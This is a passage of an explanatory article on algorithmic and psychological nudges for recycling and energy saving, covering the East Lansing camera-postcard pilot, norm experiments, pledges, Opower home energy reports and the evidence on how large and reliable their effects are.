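# Algorithmic nudging for pro-environmental behaviour: how it works, what it achieves and when it manipulates

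## What algorithmic nudging is and how its effects are measured

Algorithmic nudging uses software to steer people's behaviour through messages that depend on data about them. The software may choose who gets a message, what it says or when it arrives. Environmental versions target small, repeated acts, such as sorting rubbish or heating a room, whose effects add up across the homes in a city.

In a typical case from early 2023, some households in East Lansing, Michigan, received a postcard after putting out their recycling in plastic bags. Cameras on the collection truck had photographed the load, software had identified the bag, and the postcard showed the photograph with everything else blurred. The Recycling Partnership's *Personalized Recycling Education to Reduce Contamination* (2024) describes the pilot, which the non-profit ran with the city and a technology company, Prairie Robotics.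 Households were sent a postcard after one bagged load, or after loose bags, plastic film or polystyrene foam were found twice. The postcard carried no penalty, and residents could ignore it.

Plastic bags generally cannot go in kerbside recycling bins, and the wrong items can spoil a whole load, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequent Questions on Recycling*. Bags also wrap around the axles of sorting machines. Recyclers call such items "tanglers", according to CBS News' *Plastic Bags, Batteries Causing Big Problems For Recycling Centers*. The contamination rate is the share of material collected for recycling that does not belong there, and most recycling projects of this kind try to reduce it.

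### What counts as a nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" with their 2008 book *Nudge*. Their definition rests on choice architecture, the setting in which people choose, such as the order of dishes on a menu or a box that is already ticked. According to the full definition, given in *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022), a nudge changes this setting to alter behaviour predictably, forbids nothing, leaves economic incentives roughly unchanged and is "easy and cheap to avoid".

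Sunstein (2014), in *Nudging*, distinguishes nudges from mandates, bans and economic incentives. To keep plastic bags out of collection carts, a city could enforce a ban by refusing to empty the cart, create an incentive by charging for each spoiled load, or nudge residents with a postcard. The line between nudges and incentives is blurry. Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, notes that Sunstein counts a five-cent charge for a shopping bag as a nudge but does not count a tax as one, and asks what the objective difference is between five cents and five dollars. The original definition requires only that a nudge not "significantly" change economic incentives. This ambiguity hardly matters for postcards, which cost the recipient nothing.

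The distinction between nudges and plain information matters much more. Sunstein's list of ten important nudges includes disclosure, warnings, reminders and telling people about their own past choices, as a photograph of last week's recycling does. Hansen objects that if facts and rational argument count as nudges, it is hard to say what is new about nudging. He would keep the word for influence that works by using people's biases, habits and limited attention, independently of any facts or arguments supplied. Carlsson, Gravert and colleagues (2019), in *Nudging as an Environmental Policy Instrument*, similarly distinguish nudges from product labels, whose main purpose they take to be better information.

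East Lansing tried two versions of its postcard. The "Educational Nudge" only explained what is recyclable, so it barely qualifies as a nudge under Hansen's definition. The "Emotional Nudge" asked residents to think about the future of their waste. In *Optimizing Curbside Recycling Behaviors through AI Generated Feedback*, McKie, Sharma and colleagues use the terms "pure" and "moral suasion" for the same distinction. Confusingly, the "pure" nudge is the purely informational one.

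But even the educational postcard did more than inform. A photograph of the recipient's own plastic bag is harder to ignore than a leaflet that lists plastic bags among the forbidden items. A source quoted by Waste Dive said that seeing the photograph "makes an impression that is close to home". Residents can also tell from it that someone looked at their waste. Most messages of this sort combine information with other kinds of influence, and the broad definition of nudging covers them all. Under that definition, however, a success credited to nudging may be largely due to telling people something they did not know. How much a message informs also matters for judging whether it manipulates, because correcting a false belief is one of the least objectionable ways to influence someone.

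A green nudge is a nudge meant to reduce harm to the environment. Carlsson and colleagues define it in terms of negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. The technique can be the same as in an ordinary nudge. For example, default enrolment is used both for pensions, where it is meant to benefit the employees enrolled, and for green electricity tariffs, where it is mainly meant to benefit other people. A customer who prefers a cheaper tariff may not be making a mistake, so the usual defence of nudges, that they help people do what they really want, does not always apply to green nudges.

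Carlsson and colleagues also sort nudges by how they work. Cognitive nudges make an option easier or more noticeable. Moral nudges draw on people's wish to follow norms, gain status or think well of themselves. A postcard with a photograph and an appeal to conscience probably works in both ways.

### The loop

An algorithmic system runs in a cycle. It observes behaviour, estimates what would change it, chooses or writes a message, delivers it, measures the response and updates the estimate.

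Health researchers have built such systems for phones and have precise terms for the parts. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* illustrates these terms with a programme for people giving up smoking. There is a decision point every two hours of the waking day. At each one, the software applies a decision rule, a set of if-then statements, to a tailoring variable, here the person's self-reported stress. The rule selects a prompt to try a low-effort coping strategy, a prompt to try a more demanding one, or no prompt. The no-prompt option makes sense because the system could otherwise interrupt someone eight times a day. The short-term outcome is whether the person used any coping strategy in the past hour. The long-term goal is seven straight days without smoking by week 12.

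The East Lansing pilot fits the same scheme. Each collection was a decision point, the photographed contamination was the tailoring variable, and "one bagged load or two loose items" was the decision rule. The short-term outcome was contamination in later collections, and the long-term goal was cleaner recycling across the city.

But software handled only part of this cycle. People wrote the decision rule in advance. A household's experimental group determined which version of the postcard it received, and nobody estimated which version would work better on that household. People also did the updating afterwards, when The Recycling Partnership looked at the results and decided to use the emotional message in future projects. A more fully algorithmic system would make that adjustment itself, perhaps after every collection and differently for each address. It is therefore useful to ask which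 stages the AI performs in any "AI-powered" nudge, because recognising a bag in a photograph is a very different task from working out what will stop someone using bags.

### Tailoring

Tailoring means fitting a message to one recipient's behaviour, circumstances or psychology. Each kind of tailoring needs different data, and evidence that one kind works does not show that the others do.

The photograph is an example of tailoring to past behaviour. This kind of tailoring requires a record of what the household did, usually from a sensor that observes the behaviour. The record can determine who receives a message as well as what it says. In a later phase of the East Lansing project, The Recycling Partnership mailed the same card to all households that had put their carts out on fewer than a quarter of collection days.

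Tailoring to circumstances uses information such as time and place. A message about plastic film has to match what the local plant accepts. Sunstein emphasises that a reminder should reach people when they can act on it immediately, which for recycling might mean the evening before collection. The stress reading in the smoking programme is also a circumstance, because it measures a state that changes within hours.

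Tailoring to psychological traits is the most ambitious kind, and it requires either a questionnaire or an inference about personality from other data. Mills, Costa and Sunstein (2023), in *AI, Behavioural Science, and Consumer Welfare*, argue that AI suits this work because older methods test traits more or less one at a time. By their rough estimate, without a theory to narrow them down, the number of possible models for *n* variables is *n* factorial, which is more than 3.6 million for ten variables. A deep-learning model can process a whole personality profile at once, together with the time and location. But this argument only concerns how much information a model can handle. A model might predict very well who recycles badly and still be no help in choosing a message that would change their behaviour.

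### Measuring an effect

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of postcards on recycling contamination from the effect of other changes over the same period. East Lansing's city-wide contamination rate fell from 14.7% before its postcard project to 11.4% after it, but East Lansing is a university town, and The Recycling Partnership itself warns that students coming and going could cause swings in the data.

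A control group helps separate the effect of a message from whatever else happens in town, because it consists of similar households that experience the same events but do not get the message. The best way to form one is a randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance. Because assignment does not depend on income, habits or good intentions, the groups in a large enough trial start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Sunstein calls such trials indispensable because some nudges that look promising turn out to fail. The East Lansing pilot had a control group. The Recycling Partnership's account describes groups with equal numbers of collection routes and similar income, race and education, but does not mention random assignment. The pilot therefore provides decent evidence, though weaker than a randomised trial of the same size would.

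A control group can also mislead if it wasn't selected in the same way as the treated group. Mailing cards to households that rarely put out their carts appeared to work very well. After three mailings, their average set-out rate, the share of collection days on which a household puts out its cart, had risen from 18% to 35%. The comparison group was the city's population as a whole. But a household can land on a list of low users because the family was away for a month, and its rate will then rise again even without a card. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The city as a whole, which was not selected for low use, would show no such rebound. A fairer test would mail cards to a randomly chosen half of the low users and compare them with the other half.

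Sample size also matters, because small groups tend to differ more by chance. Suppose households have an average contamination rate of 20%, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 percentage points. The typical chance gap between the averages of two groups of *n* households is then 20 × √(2/*n*) points. With 50 households in each group, that is 4 points, enough to hide a sizeable effect or be mistaken for one. With 5,000 in each, it is 0.4 points. Vereckey, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a much larger trial, a randomised field experiment on recycling messages by Catherine Tucker and colleagues with a sample of more than 380,000.

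Suppose the postcards reduce contamination from 20% to 16%. That is a fall of 4 percentage points, or a relative fall of 20%. A fall from 2% to 1.6% is also a relative fall of 20%, but it removes only 4 tonnes of rubbish from 1,000 tonnes of recycling, while the first removes 40 tonnes.

Relative changes look largest when the starting rate is low. Carlsson and colleagues list a trial in which making a green electricity contract the default raised its uptake from 0.6% to 5.6%, which they give as an increase of 860%. They list an increase of only 45% for a restaurant that moved its vegetarian dish to a more visible place, although the share of vegetarian dishes sold rose by 6 percentage points, slightly more than the 5-point rise in the electricity trial. East Lansing's drop from 14.7% to 11.4% is 3.3 points, but The Recycling Partnership's headline figure for it is 22.5%.

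To compare or pool trials on different behaviours, such as recycling and electricity use, researchers need a measure without units. The standardised effect, written *d*, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. In the invented city, a 4-point fall with a standard deviation of 20 points gives *d* = 4/20 = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. In a more uniform town, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same fall would give *d* = 0.4 even though the effect at the sorting plant would be the same, so *d* is a poor guide to the change in tonnes.

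A single measure is rarely enough to evaluate a nudge. A household can eliminate contamination in its recycling by giving up recycling altogether, so the East Lansing project tracked set-out rates as well as contamination. Mills and colleagues add that when AI delivers an environmental nudge, the final evaluation must include the energy the AI uses.

### Intentions and behaviour

Many studies of environmental messages show people a message online and ask what they plan to do, but don't measure what they actually do. The difference between the two is called the intention-behaviour gap, and it seems to be wide for environmental behaviour.

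Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, argue against relying on such answers. They were replying to an online study of nearly 8,000 people. According to its title, behavioural interventions "motivate action" on climate change, but its outcomes were intentions, as the researchers acknowledged in their limitations section. Dablander and colleagues cite meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies) in which intentions explain about 18 to 28% of the variance in behaviour, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Intentions therefore help predict behaviour, but in one study the paper cites, only 12.8% of the households that intended to take measures against heat stress did so.

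Their second argument is the stronger one. Even if people with firmer intentions do act more, it doesn't follow that a message which raises intentions will raise action by a similar amount, or at all. Ticking a box that says "I will recycle more" costs nothing, and a message in favour of recycling also tells the respondent which box to tick. The message that wins a contest over intentions might therefore lose one over behaviour. To rule this out, someone would have to show that effects on intentions and effects on behaviour go together across interventions, and Dablander and colleagues say that nobody has. (Their remark that turnout at protests falls far short of what surveys predict rests partly on personal experience, and is worth less.)

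Meters, cameras and audits of sorted waste avoid the problem because they record the act itself. Carlsson and colleagues exclude self-reported and hypothetical outcomes from their review. Instruments also make errors. Michigan's state government reports in *East Lansing finds an intelligent solution to household recycling errors* (2024) that 0.5% of postcards were sent by mistake, but this figure doesn't count any bags the cameras missed.

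People can also change their behaviour because they know they are being monitored, which researchers call a Hawthorne effect. Carlsson and colleagues describe a trial in which an airline sent its pilots personal fuel-saving targets. The airline saved more than 6.8 million kilograms of fuel in eight months, mostly because the pilots knew they were being monitored. The targets added a further 1 to 10%. Researchers can separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of a nudge only if they monitor the control group in the same way. In East Lansing, the trucks' cameras also recorded the control households, so the cameras alone cannot explain a difference between those households and the ones that got postcards.

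## The psychology experiments behind the messages

Most environmental messages tell people what others do or approve of, ask them for a promise, or help them plan. Psychologists tried these techniques on handbills, door hangers and hotel signs long before software chose who would receive the messages. Many of the experiments were small, and some of the most famous results have held up poorly in later tests.

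### Two kinds of norm

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, divided social norms into two types. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and it influences people because the behaviour of a crowd is evidence about what works. An injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of, and it influences people through the prospect of praise or blame. The two usually agree, but they conflict in a littered street where nearly everyone disapproves of littering. The theory's main claim is that a norm affects behaviour mostly when people are paying attention to it.

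In the first of five experiments, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars in a multi-storey car park, which the researchers had either cleaned or covered in litter. Each visitor found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. On the way, some had seen a member of the research team drop a similar handbill, while others had passed someone who just walked by. Seeing someone litter raised the share of drivers who dropped their own handbill from 32% to 54% in the littered car park, but lowered it from 14% to 6% in the clean one.

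If people simply copied each other, littering should have gone up in both places. The researchers proposed that the litterer drew attention to the floor, and so to what most people had done there. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, meaning chance could easily have produced it, but the difference between the two was significant.

The researchers then looked for the same dip elsewhere. At an amusement park, 18% of visitors dropped a leaflet on a clean path, 10% on a path with one leaflet on it, and about 40% on the most littered paths. The dip from 18% to 10% could again have been chance. The dip was clearer among 484 participants in a women's dormitory, where 10.7% littered on a clean floor, 3.6% when the only litter was a hollowed-out watermelon rind, and 26.7% when there was litter everywhere.

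The researchers got the idea for testing injunctive norms on a windy day, when the litter in the car park had blown into a neat line against a wall and almost nobody added to it. They guessed that visitors thought someone had swept it up, which would be a sign of disapproval. They repeated the experiment with the litter in piles. After watching someone drop a handbill, 18% of visitors littered when the existing litter was in piles and 45% when it was scattered. In the last experiment, the researchers put the norm on the handbills. Library visitors dropped 10% of the handbills printed with a request not to litter and 25% of those advertising the local art museum.

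The finding that people litter less in clean surroundings has held up better than the odd finding about a single piece of litter. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter in an open teaching text, reports that a 2021 replication again found that littering depended on whether the surroundings were clean. But the replication also found that a single piece of litter could be enough to start people littering. The broader finding is the useful one for anyone writing messages, because drawing attention to what most people do helps only where most people already behave well.

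### The Petrified Forest signs

Officials often try to show that a problem is serious by announcing how common it is, which makes the bad behaviour look normal. Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona used to warn visitors that thieves were taking 14 tons of petrified wood a year, mostly in small pieces. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) tested four signs there over five weeks. They laid 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths, put a sign at the start and counted the missing pieces two hours later.

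Visitors took 7.92% of the pieces of petrified wood when the sign read "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park", and 1.67% when it asked them not to remove the wood. Theft was about 5% with each of two positively worded signs, one asking visitors to leave the wood where it was and the other saying that the vast majority of past visitors had done so.

The percentages are less reliable than they sound. They represent about 19 stolen pieces out of 240 for the worst sign and 5 out of 300 for the best, and the statistical test treated every piece as a separate decision, although one family could have taken several. The trial also had no condition without a sign. It therefore supports asking people not to steal over telling them that many others do, but it can't show that the worst sign caused more theft than no sign at all.

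For years the park's theft signs had advertised a descriptive norm that was unhelpful and, as far as old photographs can show, false. The park's palaeontologist and archivist found 200 photographs, some from the 1880s, and photographed the same spots again. KNAU (2018), an Arizona public radio station, reported that visitors had barely disturbed the wood in a century and that staff took down the signs. Some of the "missing" wood may be under paved walkways, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

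### Hotel towels

The best-known evidence for descriptive norms comes from hotel bathrooms. In *A Room with a Viewpoint*, Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) randomly assigned 190 rooms in an American hotel to one of two signs. One asked guests to reuse their towels to help save the environment. The other added that almost 75% of guests did so. Reuse was 35.1% with the environmental appeal and 44.1% with the norm. That is a useful gain for a change of wording, but the test statistic was 3.72, just short of the 3.84 that researchers conventionally require for statistical significance.

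A second experiment at the same hotel compared five signs, using 1,595 observations. The environmental appeal again produced the lowest reuse rate, 37.2%. Signs citing the norms of hotel guests, citizens, or men and women produced rates between 40.9% and 44.0%. The highest rate, 49.3%, came from a sign stating that 75% of the guests who had stayed in that room had reused their towels. The researchers called this norm of one's immediate surroundings a "provincial" norm. Guests had no good reason to care what earlier occupants of their room did, and people in a separate survey rated that group as the least important to their identity. The researchers suggest that people have learned to follow local norms because they are usually informative, and do so even when they aren't.

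This result has not replicated well, although it appeals to anyone who wants to tailor messages, since software can easily insert a room number or a street name. In *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, Bohner and Schlüter (2014) closely replicated the study in a German hotel, with 724 observations. Towel reuse was 83.7% with the environmental appeal and 81.9% with the norm messages. The same-room signs did significantly worse than the signs about hotel guests in general, at 78.0% against 85.6%. A second German hotel also showed no advantage for norms, although any message was better than none.

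German guests reused their towels so often that there was little room for improvement, which may explain part of the failure. The norm was still new information to them, since Germans in a pilot survey guessed on average that only 46% of guests reused towels.

Bohner and Schlüter also review two earlier attempts. In Alpine resorts, Reese, Loew and Steffgen found that guests used fewer towels when the message described previous guests in the same room than when it described guests in general, but norm messages overall did no better than the environmental appeal. At an American resort, Schultz, Khazian and Zaleski found no effect from a purely descriptive norm, despite almost 400 observations per condition. They then combined descriptive norms with a statement that many guests cared about saving energy. Only the general version raised reuse. But the same-room signs gave the real figure for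 each room, from 33% to 92%, so some guests learned that most previous guests in their room had not reused their towels.

In 2016 Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers pooled seven towel studies, most of them not significant individually, and calculated a Bayes factor of about 37, meaning that the combined data were about 37 times more probable if the messages worked than if they had no effect. Carlsson, Schimmack and colleagues (2017), not the Carlsson team that reviewed green nudges, rejected the method. Replication Index's *Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (2016), a summary of their critique, attributes the high figure partly to the assumption that the true effect was the same in every hotel. Without that assumption, the original studies gave "at best weak evidence". Asking guests to reuse towels probably does work. Telling them that other guests do so may add something, but a gain of nine percentage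 points can't be relied on.

### Comparing households with their neighbours

A descriptive norm can also reach people who are already doing better than average. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues tested how they respond in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007). In San Marcos, California, they hung messages on the doors of 290 households, showing each household its recent electricity use and the neighbourhood average. A randomly chosen half also got a hand-drawn face, happy if the household had used less than average and sad if it had used more.

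Among households whose message had no face, heavy users cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, from 21.47 to 20.25. Light users increased theirs by 0.89, from 10.38 to 11.27. The researchers call this increase a boomerang effect, and think the average drew both groups towards it. Light users who got a happy face increased their use by only 0.24 kilowatt-hours a day, which was not statistically significant. Heavy users who got a sad face cut theirs by 1.72. Utilities later based home energy reports on much the same comparison.

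In this study, regression to the mean could explain both the fall in energy use among high users and the rise among low users, even if the door hangers had no effect. East Lansing's mailings to low users had the same problem. Every household received feedback, so there was no untreated group to rule this out. The study is nevertheless a standard citation for the claim that norm messages lead low users to use more.

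The comparison between light users with and without the happy face doesn't have this problem, because both groups should regress equally. But it is less decisive than the usual accounts suggest. The researchers tested each group against its own starting point, and finding a significant rise in only one group does not establish a difference between the two. The published figures imply that the gap between the groups was 0.65 kilowatt-hours a day, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.45. Three weeks later they imply a gap of 0.88, with a standard error of about 0.43, which is just enough to be significant. The later analysis left out 41 households that had moved from one side of the average to the other. This is some evidence that approval helps, and adding it costs almost nothing.

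The boomerang matters more when a few heavy users pull up the average, because more households are then below it. This happened in San Marcos, where 160 of the 287 households that stayed in the study were below average. Recycling contamination probably looks similar, with a few very dirty bins and many nearly clean ones. A leaflet giving the average contamination rate would then suggest to most households that they were being more careful than they needed to be. Software can avoid this by sending the comparison only to households above the average, or by thanking those below it.

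### Promises

A pledge relies on people's wish to act consistently with what they have said. If it is public, their reputation is also at stake. Shawn Burn and Stuart Oskamp tested recycling pledges in California in 1986. Boy Scouts visited households that had not been recycling and gave them a persuasive leaflet, asked them to sign a pledge, or did both. Over the next six weeks, all three groups recycled more than an untreated group, but the pledge was not clearly more effective than the leaflet. Some of the improvement may have been due to the visit itself, which every treated household received.

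In *Committing to Keep Clean*, Merkelbach, Dewies and Denktas (2021) found a far larger effect in Rotterdam, where residents often leave rubbish beside street containers instead of putting it inside. They compared three adjacent areas of one neighbourhood. In the first, city officers went door to door to explain the rules and ask residents to put up a sticker promising to keep the street clean. The city also placed boards with a similar message next to the containers. In the second, officers only explained the rules, and in the third, the control area, they did nothing. In the sticker area, the number of days a week on which new rubbish appeared beside a container fell by about two-thirds and was still low two months later. The researchers estimated the standardised effect at *d* = 2.60, well above the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call large.

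Three adjacent areas can't support an estimate like that. The researchers counted rubbish at up to ten container sites in the sticker area, but the city had treated only that one area and had not chosen it at random. If a household that regularly dumped furniture had moved away, several nearby containers could have become cleaner at once, which would have looked like an effect of the stickers. Counting more containers in the same streets would not have helped, because the same local changes could affect them all. The city would have had to randomise many separate areas.

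The areas could also affect each other. By the two-month check, the area where officers had only explained the rules was about as clean as the sticker area. Perhaps the explanations took time to work, or perhaps, as the researchers suggest, residents saw the stickers and clean pavements next door and copied their neighbours. If so, the habit could also have spread into the control area.

The value of *d* also depends on the variation against which the effect is measured. Before the trial, rubbish appeared on an average of 4.07 days a week, with a standard deviation of 1.82 days across container sites. A fall of two-thirds from that average is about 2.7 days, and dividing by the standard deviation would give a *d* of about 1.5. That figure still describes containers, so it isn't comparable with a *d* from a trial that measured individual people.

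It is also unclear how much the promises contributed. Officers reached 39% of households in the sticker area, and 74% of those accepted a sticker, so only 29% of households got the full treatment. Unless those households had been leaving most of the rubbish, their own promises cannot directly explain a two-thirds fall. The boards may have caused much of it, or the stickers may have influenced neighbours who never made a promise. The trial justifies testing pledges properly, but it is not good grounds for expecting effects this large.

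### Plans

People can promise to recycle without deciding when or how, and people with good intentions forget. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed adding an implementation intention to the goal, which is a plan of the form "when X happens, I will do Y". For example, someone whose goal is to recycle more might plan, "When I finish the milk, I will rinse the bottle and put it in the recycling." The empty bottle then works as a cue that brings the action to mind, so the person doesn't have to remember the goal or decide again.

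In an early test, Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report over the Christmas holidays about how they had spent Christmas Eve. Those who had first written down when and where they would write it were more than twice as likely to finish on time. Rob Holland and colleagues later tried the method on recycling in a Dutch company. Employees who planned when, where and how they would recycle paper and plastic cups threw much less of both in the ordinary bin, and were still doing so two months later.

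Planning is meant to close the gap between what people intend to do and what they actually do. But it only helps people who already want to act and know what to do. A resident who wrongly believes that recycling belongs in plastic bags needs correct instructions before a plan can help.

### The same sign in five places

Campaigns often combine several behavioural techniques. Linder, Lindahl and Borgström (2018), in *Using Behavioural Insights to Promote Food Waste Recycling in Urban Households*, surveyed residents of a Stockholm suburb to find out what stopped them sorting food waste, then designed a leaflet based on their answers. Households in the area that received it sorted more food waste than those in a comparison area, and a smaller difference remained eight months later. A trial like this can show that a leaflet works, but not which part of it is effective or whether it would work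 elsewhere.

Mundt, Batzke and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and context dependency of social norm interventions*, examined the role of place by using nearly the same sign in five German field experiments with 1,163 people. The sign showed a stick figure called Toni, who was "cool and environmentally conscious" and took only one paper towel, and ended by asking readers to be like Toni. In the later experiments, the researchers changed the behaviour to going without a plastic coffee lid or wearing a face mask.

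| Setting | People | Without the sign | With the sign | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University washroom | 179 | 3.11 towels each | 2.45 | 0.48 |
| Christmas market washroom | 183 | 2.54 towels each | 2.19 | 0.32 |
| University washroom, "take one" | 168 | 3.50 towels each | 2.89 | 0.46 |
| Same washroom, "do not take more than one" | 168 | 3.50 towels each | 2.95 | 0.40 |
| Station café | 206 | 47.1% took a lid | 46.1% | 0.02 |
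| Bakery | 345 | 16.9% put on a mask | 29.2% | 0.39 |

(The two rows for the third experiment share a control group of 86 people.)

The washroom result held up in three separate experiments, so it has stronger support than most nudges. Positive and negative wording worked about equally well, unlike in the Petrified Forest. At the station café, the sign had no effect. Mundt and colleagues suggest that travellers were too rushed to notice it, or needed a lid to avoid spilling coffee on the way to a train. The second explanation seems especially plausible, because a spill of hot coffee is a much bigger inconvenience than doing without a third paper towel. But the researchers tested lids at only one café, so they could not separate the two explanations. They propose repeating the experiment in a café where customers have more time.

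Mundt and colleagues describe the sign as combining an injunctive and a descriptive norm. The descriptive part is doubtful, because a cartoon character who takes one towel is not evidence of what most people do. The control groups saw no sign, so the effect could be due to the request, the joke or the reminder. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about norms, but they are fairly encouraging for people who design messages, because a friendly request without statistics reduced towel use by 14% to 21%.

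### Messages that backfire

Pictures of watching eyes are another popular nudge, meant to make people feel observed and so careful about their reputation. Lotti, Barile and Manfredi (2023), in *Improving recycling sorting behaviour with human eye nudges*, put them above bins at a British university. At nine sets of bins, they added the eyes to the existing sorting instructions. Errors in the mixed recycling, as a share of its weight, fell by about 7 percentage points relative to a control building. At another five sets, which had the eyes but no instructions, errors rose by about 4.5 points.

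The increase at those five sets of bins may simply reflect the loss of sorting instructions, rather than the eyes confusing people or putting them off. The bins had carried instructions before the experiment, and the researchers took them down when they put up the eyes, which didn't show people what was recyclable. Testing this explanation would have required bins with neither eyes nor instructions. The researchers' own interpretation is that eyes help by drawing attention to the instructions. That fits the data, although five sets of bins on two floors is a small sample.

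There is stronger evidence that environmental wording can itself cause errors. In *Pro-Environmental Waste Receptacle Labeling Can Increase Recycling Contamination*, Catlin, Wang and Manuel handed out drinks in non-recyclable foam cups on a university campus. A bin marked "Recycle" stood next to one marked either "Trash" or "Landfill". With the "Trash" label, 25.0% of the cups ended up in the recycling, compared with 54.5% (67 of 123) with the "Landfill" label. In a second experiment, adding an appeal not to destroy the earth to the rubbish bin raised the share in the recycling from about 20% to about 60%.

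The researchers attribute this to guilt. People dislike being wasteful, so a reminder of where rubbish goes makes them want the cup to be recyclable. The label probably motivated people to recycle, but not to sort correctly. The same wording might have looked successful with aluminium cans instead of foam cups. East Lansing's emotional postcard ran a similar risk, but its photograph showed residents which item didn't belong. Without that correction, an emotional appeal could lead people to put more non-recyclable items in their carts, and a city that measured only the weight of its recycling would count this as progress.

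### What a system can truthfully say

Cameras on a collection truck provide truthful content for some of these techniques. For example, a second postcard can confirm that the plastic bag shown on the first has gone, subject to the camera's errors. Reminders and planning prompts need only the collection day and the local rules. The prompt "When you take the recycling out on Tuesday evening, empty it out of the bag" makes no claim about anyone else. A reminder of a pledge also requires a record that the resident made one.

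Senders can also express their own approval. The faces in San Marcos came from the researchers, and a city can likewise thank a household for a clean cart. Cameras don't record opinions, so the city would have to ask the neighbours before saying that they approve.

"Most of your neighbours" is harder to support, even with a photograph of every load. Suppose that 12% of the households on a route put out a plastic bag in any given week, and that each household is equally likely to do so. Then 88% get it right in a single week, but about 64% get it wrong at least once over eight collections (1 − 0.88⁸). The same records would support both "most of your neighbours keep bags out" and "most of your neighbours have put out a bag recently". The hotel signs had the same problem. Their 75% figure came from a company that supplies such signs, and counted guests who reused a towel at least once during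 a stay. The researchers themselves recorded a reuse rate of about 44% on the first eligible day.

A truthful version therefore has to specify the group, the behaviour and the period, as in "last week, 88% of the carts on your route had no plastic bags". It also has to allow for bags the cameras missed, which make the route look cleaner than it is, and for households that put out no cart. Narrowing the group to a single street makes the figure less stable, as the range from 33% to 92% across hotel rooms suggests. A more local norm will also more often be unflattering or unknown. The same-room sign that worked so well in 2008 avoided this difficulty by giving every room the same figure, 75%, which came from what Goldstein and colleagues call an "ostensible" study. Inventing a norm is a moral problem as well as a factual one. On streets where most households get it wrong, an accurate comparison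 would repeat the mistake made at the Petrified Forest, and the system would do better to send instructions and a polite request.

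## How much untailored messages change behaviour

Using cameras, data and software to tailor messages is worth the cost only if tailored messages work better than the same message sent to everyone. In the largest trials, untailored messages usually change behaviour by one or two per cent. Effects are often much larger in small trials, and researchers disagree about how much of that difference is due to unpublished trials.

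### Home energy reports

The best-tested green nudge is the home energy report, which the American company Opower mailed to customers of electricity utilities, typically every month or every few months. Each two-page report compared the household's electricity use with that of 100 nearby neighbours in houses of similar size and gave tips on saving energy. The reports were partly tailored, because the figures and some of the tips depended on the household's own consumption. But every household got the same kind of comparison, and nobody tried to work out which argument would persuade each one.

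Opower ran nearly all its programmes as randomised trials, because it is easy to withhold a letter from a randomly chosen group. Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, used data on 600,000 households to estimate that the average programme cut electricity use by 2.0%. A utility would have to raise its prices by 11 to 20% to get the same short-run saving. This comparison makes the saving look large partly because people hardly react to electricity prices in the short run.

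The effect shrank as the programme spread. By February 2013, Opower had started 111 trials with 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) found an average first-year saving of 1.31%, or 0.47 kilowatt-hours a day, enough to run an old 60-watt bulb for about eight hours. Households at the first ten sites saved 1.7%, compared with 1.26% at the next 101.

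Predictions based on the early trials were too high for later sites, even though ten randomised trials with half a million households across the country would normally count as solid replication. Allcott tried to correct for differences between households at the early and later sites, such as house size and electric heating, but his two methods still gave predictions 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high. In a national programme, an error of that size would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year.

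The letters worked better at the early sites partly because of who received them. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had more to cut. Investor-owned utilities, whose customers responded less, mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked. Starting with the most responsive people is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it means that pilots tend to overstate the effect of a wider rollout. The San Marcos door hangers, tested in a wealthy Californian suburb, are an extreme case, with effects that Allcott notes were three to six times as large as those at even the first ten Opower sites. Cities that volunteer for a recycling pilot are probably keener than average too.

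Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied how long the savings last in the three longest-running programmes, with 234,000 households. After about two years, the programmes stopped sending letters to a randomly chosen part of the treated group.

At one site with daily meter readings, electricity use fell by about 0.2 kilowatt-hours a day in the week after each of the first four reports and then gradually rose again, a pattern the researchers call "action and backsliding". Households on quarterly reports gave up about half of their initial effort within two months. Later reports produced drops less than a fifth as large, but by then the underlying saving had grown. Across the three sites, it reached about 3% in the second year. When the reports stopped, this saving shrank by only 10 to 20% a year. Households that kept receiving reports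 saved 50 to 60% more over the following years than those whose reports had stopped.

The letters can't have worked only as reminders, because their effect would then have disappeared within months. People must have formed habits or bought something more efficient. Allcott and Rogers found that joining the utilities' insulation and appliance schemes explained only a small share of the savings, which leaves habits and small purchases such as light bulbs. The programmes saved $100 to $149 of electricity per household over four to five years, compared with $41 to $63 if the savings had ended when the letters did, as regulators had assumed.

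These three programmes were among Opower's earliest, so their 3% is probably higher than a typical utility could expect. The timing of the responses still matters for recycling trials. A trial that checks bins only in the week after a postcard will miss the backsliding that follows the initial response, and the effect of a single postcard is a poor guide to the effect of a year of them.

### Nine messages in Peru

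*(Ineffective) Messages to Encourage Recycling* (Chong, Karlan and colleagues, 2013) tested nine messages in northern Peru, based on the kinds of psychology experiment described above, and all nine failed. The researchers worked with PRISMA, a non-profit that was extending a door-to-door recycling service to new neighbourhoods. They randomly assigned 6,718 households to receive either no flier or a flier with one of the messages, delivered a week before PRISMA's canvassers called.

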